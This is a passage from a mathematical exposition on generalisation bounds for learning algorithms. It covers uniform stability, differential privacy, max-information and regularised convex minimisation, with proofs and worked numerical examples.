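where $\Delta_w$ is the excess empirical loss of $w$. The second term is the Lipschitz constant times the largest possible distance from $w$ to the empirical minimiser. Since the bound holds for all outputs at once, it also covers randomised algorithms, for every seed. The proof does not need the individual losses to be strongly convex. It is enough that the empirical loss grows quadratically with the distance from its set of minimisers.

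The constant is again much larger than simple cases need. Take the loss $\frac14\|w - z\|^2$ with records in the unit ball, so that $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. The empirical minimiser is the average of the records, and with $n = 10{,}000$ its expected excess population loss is at most 0.000025. McDiarmid's inequality, applied to the distance between the average and the true mean, shows that the excess is below about 0.0004 on 99% of samples. The general theorem's bound for the same $n$ is 1.7, and it drops below 1 only at about 17,000 records.

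The fast rate also has a consequence for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. Add the regulariser $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ to each loss and apply the theorem to the regularised problem, whose losses are at most $2L$-Lipschitz if $\lambda M \le L$. The regulariser is never negative and is at most $\frac\lambda2M^2$ at $w^*$, so the exact regularised minimiser has an excess population loss of at most order

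$$\frac{L^2\log(1/\rho)}{\lambda n} + \lambda M^2$$

on the original problem. Choosing $\lambda$ to balance the two terms gives $LM\sqrt{\log(1/\rho)/n}$, the optimal sampling rate times $\sqrt{\log(1/\rho)}$, for a single training run.

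## What differential privacy gives without further assumptions

Every differentially private algorithm with a bounded loss is uniformly stable, because privacy limits how much one record can change the distribution of the output. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, call this observation folklore and trace it back to 2008. They prove that if the loss lies between 0 and $B$, an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private algorithm satisfies

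$$\gamma \le (e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta)\,B.$$

### The proof

Let $S$ and $S'$ be neighbours, let $p$ and $p'$ be the densities of $A(S)$ and $A(S')$, and let $E$ be the set of outputs where $p \ge p'$. For any test record $z$,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S'), z)] &= \int \ell(w, z)\,(p(w) - p'(w))\,dw \\ &\le B\int_E (p(w) - p'(w))\,dw \\ &= B\,\big(\Pr[A(S)\in E] - \Pr[A(S')\in E]\big) \\ &\le B\,\big((e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\Pr[A(S')\in E] + \delta\big).\end{aligned}$$

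The second line drops the outputs outside $E$, whose contribution is at most zero, and replaces the loss on $E$ by its largest value. The last line applies the definition of privacy to the event $E$. The result follows because a probability is at most 1.

The proof does not use convexity or a Lipschitz condition, and privacy is the only property of the algorithm it uses. The loss on each record $z$ only needs to have range $B$, because adding a constant to the loss on $z$ does not change the difference. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss, this range is at most $2LM$.

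In the running example, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, so the bound is 1.72, which is vacuous because the loss cannot change by more than 1.

Part of the problem is that the proof uses privacy in one direction only. Write $q$ and $q'$ for the probabilities that $A(S)$ and $A(S')$ fall in $E$. Privacy gives $q \le e^{\varepsilon}q' + \delta$, and for the complement of $E$, with the samples exchanged, it gives $1 - q' \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - q) + \delta$. Adding the two inequalities yields

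$$q - q' \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

For small $\varepsilon$ this bound is about $\varepsilon/2$ instead of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it gives $\gamma \le 0.46$, which is below the range of the loss but 46 times the 0.01 needed in the example.

### Stable algorithms that are not private

The converse is false, as Wang and colleagues point out. The one-dimensional learner that outputs $k\bar z$ is a regularised minimiser, and with $k = 35$ and 10,000 records it has $\gamma = 0.007$. But it is deterministic and its output depends on the data, so it is not $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for any $\varepsilon$ and any $\delta < 1$. Unless the cut-off applies, anyone who knows the other 9,999 records can work out the last one from the output. Regularised minimisers get their stability from curvature, not randomness, so in general they are not private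 either.

A differentially private algorithm can be stable without giving meaningful privacy. Wang and colleagues show that running any algorithm on a random subset of $\sqrt n$ records makes it $(0, 1/\sqrt n)$-private, because a replaced record enters the subset with probability $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 records, the algorithm uses 100 of them and has $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The stability bound is then $0.01B$, exactly what the running example requires, but the algorithm may publish all 100 records in full. This is possible because $\delta$ adds no more to the stability bound than an equal amount of $\varepsilon$, while meaningful privacy requires $\delta$ to be far below $1/n$.

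### Lowering ε to control the gap

An algorithm that satisfies privacy with a smaller parameter $\varepsilon' < \varepsilon$ also satisfies it with $\varepsilon$. A learner can therefore add more noise than privacy requires, just to make the stability bound useful. In an appendix to their 2014 paper, Bassily and colleagues used this idea to turn their DP-ERM algorithms into population learners. They bound the expected excess population loss by a term of order $LM\varepsilon'$, a negligible term for $\delta$, and the excess empirical loss. With constants set to 1, this is

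$$LM\left(\varepsilon' + \frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon' n}\right).$$

Lowering $\varepsilon'$ reduces the bound on the gap and raises the excess empirical loss. In the running example the terms are as follows.

| $\varepsilon'$ | Gap bound, $e^{\varepsilon'} - 1$ | Excess empirical loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.004 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| 0.066 | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.133 |
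| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The best choice is $\varepsilon' = (d\log(1/\delta))^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, and the bound is then

$$2LM\,\frac{(d\log(1/\delta))^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, this bound matches the $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ rate of the 2014 paper. It improves on uniform convergence in high dimensions. With $d = 10{,}000$ features, the bound is 0.41 when $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 1. Under pure privacy, the excess empirical loss is of order $d/(\varepsilon' n)$, and the same balancing gives only a bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, the same as uniform convergence.

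The optimal rate is much lower than the balanced bound. In the example with 100 features, the optimal rate is about 0.014, while the balanced bound is 0.13, or 0.09 with the sharper stability constant. Lowering the balanced bound from 0.13 to 0.014 would take about 840,000 records. Bassily and colleagues left the right dependence on $d$ as an open problem, which the 2019 analysis of noisy gradient descent settled.

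### Why this misses the optimal rate

The stability bound depends on the privacy level but not on how far the output moves. Consider again the noisy average of 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, with $\Delta = 0.0002$ and $\sigma \approx 0.0012$, and suppose the loss is 1-Lipschitz with range 1.

The analyst can couple the outputs on two neighbouring samples so that they are equal as often as possible, which here is about 93.5% of runs. The proof above in effect assumes that the loss changes by its full range in the other 6.5%, so even the exact probability gives only $\gamma \le 0.065$. But when the outputs differ, they are on average about 0.003 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz loss changes by at most about 0.003 on average, not by 1. Multiplying 0.065 by 0.003 gives about 0.0002, which is also the value of $L\Delta$ obtained by giving both runs the same noise.

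More noise lowers the bound based on privacy but leaves $L\Delta$ unchanged. The learner with $\varepsilon' = 0.066$ therefore has a larger empirical loss in exchange for reducing a gap that may already have been tiny.

In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) also expect the general bound to be loose, because it has to cover every private algorithm. They study gradient descent across many participants who each add noise to their own updates. If all participants are honest, the paper's stability bound for convex, smooth and Lipschitz losses does not depend on the noise level. If some participants send malicious updates and the server tries to filter them out, more noise can make the algorithm less stable when privacy is weak.

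Information-based bounds can be loose in a similar way. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) describes a family of problems in which every learner's expected gap is at most $4L/\sqrt n$. But for learners that are accurate on this family, a standard measure of how much the losses reveal about the training records stays above a constant, so the resulting bound does not shrink with $n$.

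### Adaptive data analysis

Differential privacy also gives bounds that hold with high probability. Most of these bounds come from work on adaptive data analysis, where an analyst asks many questions about one sample and chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The analyst typically asks for the population average of some function with values between 0 and 1.

An analyst who receives exact sample averages can use the answers to about $\alpha^2n$ random questions to construct a new question on which the sample average is wrong by $\alpha$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is about 100 questions. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) show in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* that noisy, differentially private answers stay accurate for about $\alpha^4n^2$ questions, or 10,000 here, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier analysis by Dwork and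 colleagues guaranteed accuracy for about 1,000.

A learning algorithm fits the same description. By choosing $w$, it chooses the function $z \mapsto \ell(w, z)$ after seeing the data, and the gap is the difference between the population average and the sample average of that function. For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem of Bassily, Nissim and colleagues implies

$$\Pr\big[\,|F(A(S)) - \hat F_S(A(S))| \ge 18\varepsilon\,\big] < \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon},$$

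if $\varepsilon < 1/3$, $\delta < \varepsilon/4$ and $n \ge \log(4\varepsilon/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

The proof is a thought experiment. Suppose that the gap exceeded $18\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta/\varepsilon$.

1. Draw about $\varepsilon/\delta$ independent samples and run the algorithm on each. With probability at least $1/2$, one of the runs has a gap above $18\varepsilon$.
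2. Let a monitor that knows $P$ select a run at random, strongly favouring runs with large gaps. The monitor's expected gap is then almost as large as the largest one.
3. Changing one record affects only one run, and the random selection is itself private, so the whole procedure has a privacy parameter of order $\varepsilon$.
4. By an extension of the expected-gap argument to many samples, the selected run has an expected gap that is too small to be consistent with steps 1 and 2.

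The method works because selecting among $T$ runs multiplies $\delta$ by $T$ in the bound on the expected gap but does not change $\varepsilon$. Feldman and Vondrak later adapted this idea to uniformly stable algorithms.

The constant 18 makes the theorem weak at moderate sample sizes, and the theorem does not cover the running example's $\varepsilon = 1$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a tighter bound, but the condition on $n$ limits how small $\varepsilon$ can be. With 10,000 records and a failure probability of 0.01, the smallest allowed $\varepsilon$ is about 0.024, which gives a bound of 0.44. *On the Generalization Properties of Differential Privacy* (Nissim and Stemmer, 2015) had proved a bound of $13\varepsilon$ with a slightly larger failure probability. *Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Differentially Private Learning Algorithms* (2020) lowered the constant to 9, but the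 bound is still useless unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/9$.

### Whether order ε can be improved

In general, it cannot. Let $P$ be uniform over a list of possible records so long that a sample almost never contains repeats. Let the learner independently assign each record on the list a loss of 0 or 1. The loss is 0 with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$ for records in the training sample and with probability $1/2$ for all others.

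Replacing one training record changes the odds for two records on the list, the one that leaves and the one that enters. Together, these changes alter the probability of any output by a factor of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})}{1/2}\cdot\frac{1/2}{1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})} = e^{\varepsilon},$$

so the learner is purely $\varepsilon$-private. At $\varepsilon = 1$, its expected training loss is 0.27 and its population loss is about 0.5. The gap is 0.23 for every sample size, and for small $\varepsilon$ it is about $\varepsilon/4$.

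This is consistent with the optimal rate, even though the loss is convex. The output is a vector $w$ with one coordinate for each of the $N$ possible records, and the loss on a record is that record's coordinate, which is linear in $w$. So $L = 1$, but the radius $M$ is $\sqrt N$, and $LM/\sqrt n$ is far above 1. If we know only the range of the loss, the best possible bound is of order $\varepsilon B$, so a better bound has to use the geometry of the problem.

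The failure probability $\delta/\varepsilon$ is also tight up to a constant factor. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues prove this with a $(0, \delta)$-private algorithm that splits the sample into $1/\alpha$ blocks and releases each block with probability $\delta$. If the algorithm then treats the released records differently from all others, it has a gap of at least $\alpha$ with probability at least $\delta/(2\alpha)$. With 25 blocks of 400 people, so that $\alpha = 0.04$, and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, this lower bound is about one in eight million.

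### Max-information

Another way to get high-probability bounds is to compare the actual pair of output and sample with a pair in which the output comes from an independent sample. An independent output cannot overfit the sample it is paired with, so if the actual pair is not too different from the independent one, overfitting must be unlikely.

Approximate max-information makes the comparison precise. For a small probability $\beta$, it is the smallest number $\kappa$ such that every event $O$ satisfies

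$$\Pr[(A(S), S) \in O] \le e^{\kappa}\,\Pr[(A(S), S^*) \in O] + \beta,$$

where $S^*$ is a fresh sample independent of $S$. Take $O$ to be the event that the gap exceeds $a$. For an independent sample, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its probability by $e^{-2na^2/B^2}$. Setting $\beta = \rho/2$ and solving for $a$ shows that with probability at least $1 - \rho$,

$$F(A(S)) - \hat F_S(A(S)) \le B\sqrt{\frac{\kappa + \log(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

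The gap is therefore small if $\kappa$ is much smaller than $n$.

For pure privacy, replacing all $n$ records one at a time gives the simplest estimate, $\kappa \le n\varepsilon$. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes, this kind of argument implies generalisation only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Dwork and colleagues found a better estimate in 2015, also for pure privacy, with a leading term of $n\varepsilon^2/2$.

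The case $\delta > 0$ turned out to be harder. Rogers and colleagues treated it in 2016, but without explicit constants and only for some combinations of the parameters. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derived a new bound for $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private algorithms in February. In May, Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, gave explicit constants that hold for all values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If $\beta > n\delta$, they show that

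$$\kappa \le \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{8} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac n2\log\frac{1}{\beta - n\delta}} + \frac{n\delta}{\beta - n\delta}\,c(\varepsilon),$$

where $c(\varepsilon)$ is about 8.5 in the running example, which makes the last term negligible. If $\beta < n\delta$, no finite bound is possible, because a private algorithm may release each record with probability $\delta$.

The leading term $n\varepsilon^2/8$ corresponds to a gap of $\varepsilon B/4$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the learner that assigns losses to a long list has exactly this gap, so the constant $1/8$ is the best possible if we know only that the algorithm is private.

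Lampert and colleagues obtain smaller values for two specific algorithms. The first adds Gaussian noise to a vector computed from the sample, and its bound depends on $n$, $\beta$ and the noise per unit of sensitivity. The second is a single pass of noisy gradient descent, which divides the records into separate batches and takes one step per batch. At each step, it shortens any gradient above a fixed length, sums the batch's gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Its bound also depends on the number and size of the batches. The table shows all of these results for 10,000 records with $\varepsilon = 1$, $B = 1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, and with $\delta = 10^{-8}$ except for pure privacy.

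| What we know about the algorithm | $\kappa$ at most | Gap on 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Purely private (2015 estimate) | 5,173 | 0.51 |
| $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private | 1,413 | 0.27 |
| Gaussian noise on the output | 624 | 0.18 |
| One pass, a single batch of 10,000 | 505 | 0.16 |
| One pass, 100 batches of 100 | 99 | 0.07 |

So at $\varepsilon = 1$, where the stability bound was 1.72, max-information gives a useful bound for any private algorithm. Smaller batches improve the bound further but make the average gradient noisier. With a batch of 100, the noise has length about 1.2, while the gradients have length at most 1. With a single batch of 10,000, the noise has length 0.012. Lampert and colleagues therefore advise against very small batches in practice.

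These bounds still do not account for how little the loss changes. The value 0.18 for Gaussian output noise is the same for every sensitivity $\Delta$, as long as the noise grows in proportion to $\Delta$. In the averaging example, where $\Delta = 0.0002$, the bounded-differences argument of 2002 already gives 0.08. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 1, more data cannot bring the bound for general private algorithms below 0.25, or the one for batches of 100 below about 0.057.

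### Non-convex losses and post-processing

A bound that relies on privacy alone applies in almost any setting. Lampert and colleagues use it for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. They trained a network with 13.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using noisy gradient descent with many passes over the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, its training loss was 0.78 and its population loss was guaranteed to be at most 0.85. For a network with 1.2 million parameters trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the training loss was 0.16 and the guarantee was 0.25. A bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ would be useless for networks this large.

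In the running example, the guarantee of 0.27 covers both the logistic loss and the misclassification rate. The error on a single record jumps between 0 and 1 as $w$ changes, so it is neither convex nor Lipschitz, and the sharper bound of 0.02 for generalised linear models does not apply to it.

Wang and colleagues use this generality to characterise which problems private algorithms can learn. For bounded losses, they prove that a problem is learnable under pure privacy if and only if some purely private algorithm's excess empirical loss tends to zero for every distribution. This equivalence fails without privacy, because empirical minimisers may not work even for convex losses. If $\varepsilon$ is constant, the stability bound alone does not prove the result, so they run the algorithm on a random subset of $\sqrt n$ records, which lowers the privacy parameter from 1 to about 0.047 when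 $n = 10{,}000$.

However, some problems that ordinary algorithms can learn are impossible to learn under pure differential privacy. One is finding the threshold between 0 and 1 that separates two classes of numbers.

Post-processing preserves privacy, so the stability guarantee still holds if someone rounds a private vector, deletes its small coordinates or converts it into a classifier. Post-processing can destroy uniform stability when the learner is not private. For example, the learner that outputs $35\bar z$ has $\gamma = 0.007$, but taking the sign of its output gives the exact empirical minimiser, which has $\gamma = 2$.

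## How Lipschitz losses and strong convexity make a minimiser stable

Bounds based on privacy alone are loose because they don't account for how far the output moves. If the learner minimises a strongly convex objective, the objective's curvature limits this distance without noise and in any dimension.

Let the losses be convex and $L$-Lipschitz, and let the learner output the regularised minimiser, the vector in $W$ with the smallest value of

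$$G_S(w) = \hat F_S(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Replacing one record moves the minimiser by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$, and therefore changes the loss on any record by at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$. In the running example with $\lambda = 0.02$, both bounds are $0.01$, which is the stability the example needs. The distance $2L/(\lambda n)$ is also the minimiser's sensitivity, which determines how much noise a private learner has to add to the minimiser.

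### The proof

Let $S$ and $S'$ be neighbours that differ in one position, where $S$ contains $z$ and $S'$ contains $z'$. Let $u$ minimise $G_S$, let $v$ minimise $G_{S'}$, and let $r = \|u - v\|$.

The average of convex losses is convex, so adding the regulariser makes both objectives $\lambda$-strongly convex. At any point of $W$, such a function exceeds its minimum by at least $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance from the minimiser. We apply this to $G_S$ at $v$ and to $G_{S'}$ at $u$:

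$$G_S(v) - G_S(u) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}r^2, \qquad G_{S'}(u) - G_{S'}(v) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}r^2.$$

(This remains true if a minimiser lies on the edge of $W$. Since $W$ is convex, it contains the whole segment from $u$ to $v$, so $G_S$ cannot slope downwards from $u$ towards $v$.) Adding the two inequalities and grouping the terms by point gives

$$\lambda r^2 \le \big[G_S(v) - G_{S'}(v)\big] - \big[G_S(u) - G_{S'}(u)\big].$$

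The two objectives share the regulariser and $n - 1$ of the losses, so these cancel, and $G_S(w) - G_{S'}(w) = \frac1n\big(\ell(w, z) - \ell(w, z')\big)$. Substituting this at $v$ and at $u$ leaves

$$\lambda r^2 \le \frac{\ell(v, z) - \ell(u, z)}{n} + \frac{\ell(u, z') - \ell(v, z')}{n} \le \frac{2Lr}{n}.$$

The last step uses the Lipschitz condition on the two records that differ. Dividing by $\lambda r$ gives $r \le 2L/(\lambda n)$. The Lipschitz condition then enters a second time, to turn the distance into a change in loss. For every test record $z''$,

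$$|\ell(u, z'') - \ell(v, z'')| \le Lr \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

$L$ appears squared because a larger $L$ means that changing one training record can move the minimiser further, and that a move of a given size can change the loss on a test record more.

Gradients give a more intuitive picture. If the losses are differentiable and $u$ lies in the interior of $W$, the gradient of $G_S$ is zero at $u$, so

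$$u = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell(u, z_i).$$

Each record contributes a vector of length at most $L/(\lambda n)$, so swapping one such vector for another changes the sum by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$. The other $n - 1$ gradients also change when the minimiser moves, but for convex losses these changes oppose the move and cannot make it larger.

Neither bound can be improved in general, because the one-dimensional loss $-wz$ with records $\pm1$ attains both. Its regularised minimiser is $\bar z/\lambda$ as long as this lies between $-1$ and $1$. If 5,000 of the 10,000 records are $+1$, the minimiser is 0. Replacing a $-1$ by a $+1$ raises $\bar z$ to $2/n$, which moves the minimiser by $2/(\lambda n)$ and changes the loss on each record by the same amount.

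### Constants in the literature

In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved a bound of this kind for linear predictors. In *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026), Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues give the two-sided argument above for losses that are themselves strongly convex. They also allow other norms, such as the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, as long as both assumptions use the same norm.

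Other works give a distance bound with a constant twice as large. The proof in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* uses strong convexity only for $G_S$. For $G_{S'}$ it uses only that $v$ is a minimiser, which gives $G_{S'}(u) - G_{S'}(v) \ge 0$. Adding the inequalities leaves $\frac\lambda2r^2$ on the left instead of $\lambda r^2$, so the distance bound becomes $4L/(\lambda n)$.

Comparing formulas from different works is risky because authors define $\lambda$ and the change to the sample differently. The last column of the table converts each stability bound to use the regulariser $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ and replacement of one example.

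| Source | Curvature from | Change to the sample | Bound as stated | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | $\lambda\|w\|^2$ | removal | $\frac{L^2}{2\lambda n}$ | $\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}$ |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | $\lambda$-strongly convex losses | replacement | $\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}$ | $\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}$ |
| *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* | $\lambda$-strongly convex losses | replacement | $\frac{4L^2}{\lambda n}$ | $\frac{4L^2}{\lambda n}$ |
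| Textbook bound quoted by Bassily and colleagues in 2019 | $\lambda\|w\|^2$ | replacement | $\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}$ | $\frac{4L^2}{\lambda n}$ |

The textbook bound looks identical to the one proved above but is weaker by a factor of two.

### Keeping the regulariser out of L

The regulariser cancelled in the proof because it does not depend on the data. Only the losses on $z$ and $z'$ remained, so $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the original loss. Any other term that is the same for both samples also cancels.

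Some analyses instead fold the regulariser into each loss and treat $\ell(w, z) + \frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ as the loss on $z$. On a set of radius $M$, the regulariser has slopes of up to $\lambda M$, so the Lipschitz constant rises to $L + \lambda M$ and the stability bound to

$$\frac{2(L + \lambda M)^2}{\lambda n}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.02$, the folded bound is $0.0104$, only slightly above the direct bound of $0.01$. At $\lambda = L/M$, it is four times the direct bound. For larger $\lambda$, the folded bound increases, even though stronger regularisation makes the minimiser more stable. At $\lambda = 100$, the folded bound is $0.02$, while the direct bound is $0.000002$.

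Bassily and colleagues (2014) note that folding loses some generality but does not affect their asymptotic results. Avetisyan and colleagues keep $\lambda M$ below $L$, so that the Lipschitz constant at most doubles. Folding is convenient when a theorem requires every loss to be strongly convex, as in the fast high-probability rates. But it requires $W$ to be bounded, because the slope of $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ is unbounded on $\mathbb{R}^d$. The direct proof works even there if the original loss is Lipschitz on the whole space, and the gradient formula then shows that the minimiser has length at most $L/\lambda$.

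### What fails without each assumption

Without the strongly convex regulariser, the minimiser in the one-dimensional problem above is the sign of the sum, and replacing one record can flip it. The median can flip in the same way, because for records $\pm1$ its loss $|w - z|$ equals $1 - wz$ when $w$ lies between $-1$ and $1$.

A unique minimiser is not necessarily stable. Suppose the learner adds $w^4/4$ instead of the quadratic regulariser $w^2/2$. The objective is strictly convex but very flat near zero, and its minimiser is the cube root of $\bar z$. On the evenly split sample above, replacing one record moves the minimiser from 0 to about 0.058, compared with a move of 0.0002 under the quadratic regulariser.

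**Convexity of the losses.** Regularisation may not make the minimiser stable if the loss is not convex. Let $\ell(w, z) = -\max\{0, wz\}$, which is 1-Lipschitz, negative when $w$ and $z$ have the same sign, and zero otherwise. On the evenly split sample, the regularised objective is $-\frac12|w| + \frac\lambda2w^2$, and for $\lambda = 0.02$ it has minimisers at both $-1$ and $1$. Whichever one the learner picks, replacing some example makes the other the unique minimiser and moves the output by 2. A larger $\lambda$ brings the two minimisers closer, to $\pm1/(2\lambda)$, but the output still jumps by about $1/\lambda$, which does not shrink with $n$.

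**The Lipschitz condition on training records.** The loss $\frac12(w - z)^2$ is 1-strongly convex, and its empirical minimiser is the average of the records. Replacing one record can move this average arbitrarily far if the records are unbounded. With 10,000 records, changing one from 0 to 10,000 moves the average by 1, and changing it from 0 to a million moves the average by 100. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore allow the squared loss only when both the labels and the predictions are bounded.

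**The Lipschitz condition on test records.** A small change in the output can greatly change its loss on a record where the loss is steep. For example, suppose the regression loss is $\frac12(wx - y)^2$ and there are 10,000 training records with $x = 1$, half with $y = 0$ and half with $y = 1$. The empirical minimiser is $w = 0.5$, and changing one label from 0 to 1 moves it by only 0.0001. But the loss on a test record with $x = 1{,}000$ and $y = 0$ is $500{,}000\,w^2$, so this move raises it by about 50.

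Uniform stability is a worst-case condition, so a loss without a uniform Lipschitz constant may still be learnable. Avetisyan and colleagues analyse a family of problems that includes the loss $\|w\|^2 - 2\langle z, w\rangle$ on the unit ball, where the coordinates of $z$ are independent mean-zero normals. No finite $\gamma$ exists because $z$ can be arbitrarily long. The population loss is $\|w\|^2$, and the empirical minimiser is $\bar z$ when $\bar z$ lies in the ball. With unit variances, the expected excess population loss is about $d/n$, or 0.01 for 100 features and 10,000 records. Unlike $2L^2/(\lambda n)$, this grows with the dimension, because a typical gradient has length of order $\sqrt d$.

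### Why strongly convex Lipschitz losses need a bounded set

Strong convexity makes a loss steeper farther from its minimiser, while the Lipschitz condition limits its slope. Along a straight segment of length $D$ in $W$, the slope of a $\lambda$-strongly convex loss rises by at least $\lambda D$. If the loss is also $L$-Lipschitz, its slope stays between $-L$ and $L$, so $D \le 2L/\lambda$.

A ball of radius $M$ contains segments of length $2M$, so $\lambda \le L/M$. Bassily and colleagues (2014) state this limit in terms of the diameter of the set. Avetisyan and colleagues obtain the weaker bound $4L/\lambda$ on the diameter by comparing every point with the minimiser.

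For losses that are themselves strongly convex, the stability bound $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ on such a ball is at least $2LM/n$, which is 0.0002 in the example's units. The exact empirical minimiser has no excess empirical loss, so its expected excess population loss is also at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$. In the earlier example of $\frac14\|w - z\|^2$ with records in the unit ball, where $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, this bound is 0.0004. The true excess is at most 0.000025, so the bound is at least 16 times too large.

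### Balancing stability against bias

If the losses are merely convex, like the logistic loss, the learner can choose $\lambda$ freely, but the regulariser pulls the output towards zero and worsens the fit.

To bound this bias, let $\hat w$ be the regularised minimiser and $w^*$ the best vector for the population. Since the regulariser is never negative and $\hat w$ minimises $G_S$,

$$\hat F_S(\hat w) \le G_S(\hat w) \le G_S(w^*) = \hat F_S(w^*) + \frac\lambda2\|w^*\|^2.$$

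The expected value of $\hat F_S(w^*)$ is $F(w^*)$, and $\|w^*\|$ is at most $M$. Adding the bound on the generalisation gap gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat w) - F(w^*)\big] \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda M^2}{2}.$$

The table shows the two terms in the running example. Since $L = 1$, the first term is also the bound on how far the minimiser moves.

| $\lambda$ | Stability, $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ | Bias, $\lambda M^2/2$ | Sum |
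|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.5002 |

The sum is smallest at $\lambda = 2L/(M\sqrt n)$, where both terms equal $LM/\sqrt n$. Without privacy, the regularised minimiser therefore has an expected excess population loss of at most

$$\frac{2LM}{\sqrt n}.$$

This has the optimal order and does not depend on the dimension. With the one-sided constant, the best sum would be $2\sqrt2\,LM/\sqrt n$, or 0.028 in the example. Reaching 0.02 would then take twice as many records.

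If the learner knows that the best vector is short, it can regularise more strongly, because the bias depends on $\|w^*\|$ and not on $M$. With $\|w^*\| = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, both terms of the bound are 0.001, so the bound falls from 0.02 to 0.002.

For logistic regression, the bound of 0.02 is no improvement, because the unregularised minimiser of a generalised linear model has the same guarantee. The benefit of regularisation in the running example is a small sensitivity. For general convex losses, regularisation also makes learning possible where plain minimisation fails.

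A common explanation of regularisation is that it restricts the learner to a smaller set of vectors, on which uniform convergence works better. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* has an example where this explanation fails. Each record shows a random half of the coordinates, and the loss is the distance from $w$ to an unknown centre $c$, measured on the visible coordinates only:

$$\ell(w, b) = \|b \odot (w - c)\|.$$

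Here $b$ is a vector of independent fair 0s and 1s, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In the paper's version, $c$ is part of the record. The unit vector along coordinate $j$ is $e_j$. If the dimension is high enough, there is probably some coordinate $j$ where $b$ is 0 in every record of the sample.

Suppose the learner minimises the empirical loss subject to $\|w\| \le r$. If the centre is the origin, $re_j$ has zero empirical loss but a population loss of $r/2$, so $r$ has to shrink to zero as $n$ grows. If the centre is $e_1$, $r$ has to approach 1 instead. No choice of $r$ works for both distributions, but the penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda = 2/\sqrt n$ does, because it makes the minimiser stable without excluding any vector.

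### Approximate minimisers

The results so far concern exact minimisers. In practice, numerical solvers stop early, and private algorithms cannot return the exact minimiser at all. Suppose that the output $\tilde w$ is within $\alpha$ of the minimum, so that $G_S(\tilde w) \le G_S(u) + \alpha$. Strong convexity limits the distance from $\tilde w$ to $u$, and the Lipschitz condition turns the distance into a loss:

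$$\|\tilde w - u\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{\lambda}}, \qquad F(\tilde w) \le F(u) + L\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{\lambda}}.$$

Replacing one record moves the approximate minimiser by at most $2L/(\lambda n) + 2\sqrt{2\alpha/\lambda}$. The second term arises because each of the two outputs may differ from its own exact minimiser. The bound on the population loss therefore depends on the square root of the empirical error $\alpha$.

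Because of the square root, the solver must be very accurate. In the example with $\lambda = 0.02$, an empirical error of $0.01$ gives an extra term of 1, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Reducing the extra term to $0.01$ requires $\alpha = 10^{-6}$. In general, an extra loss of at most $a$ requires $\alpha \le \lambda a^2/(2L^2)$. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, $\lambda$ has to be of order $a/M^2$ to keep the bias small, so $\alpha$ has to be of order $a^3/(L^2M^2)$.

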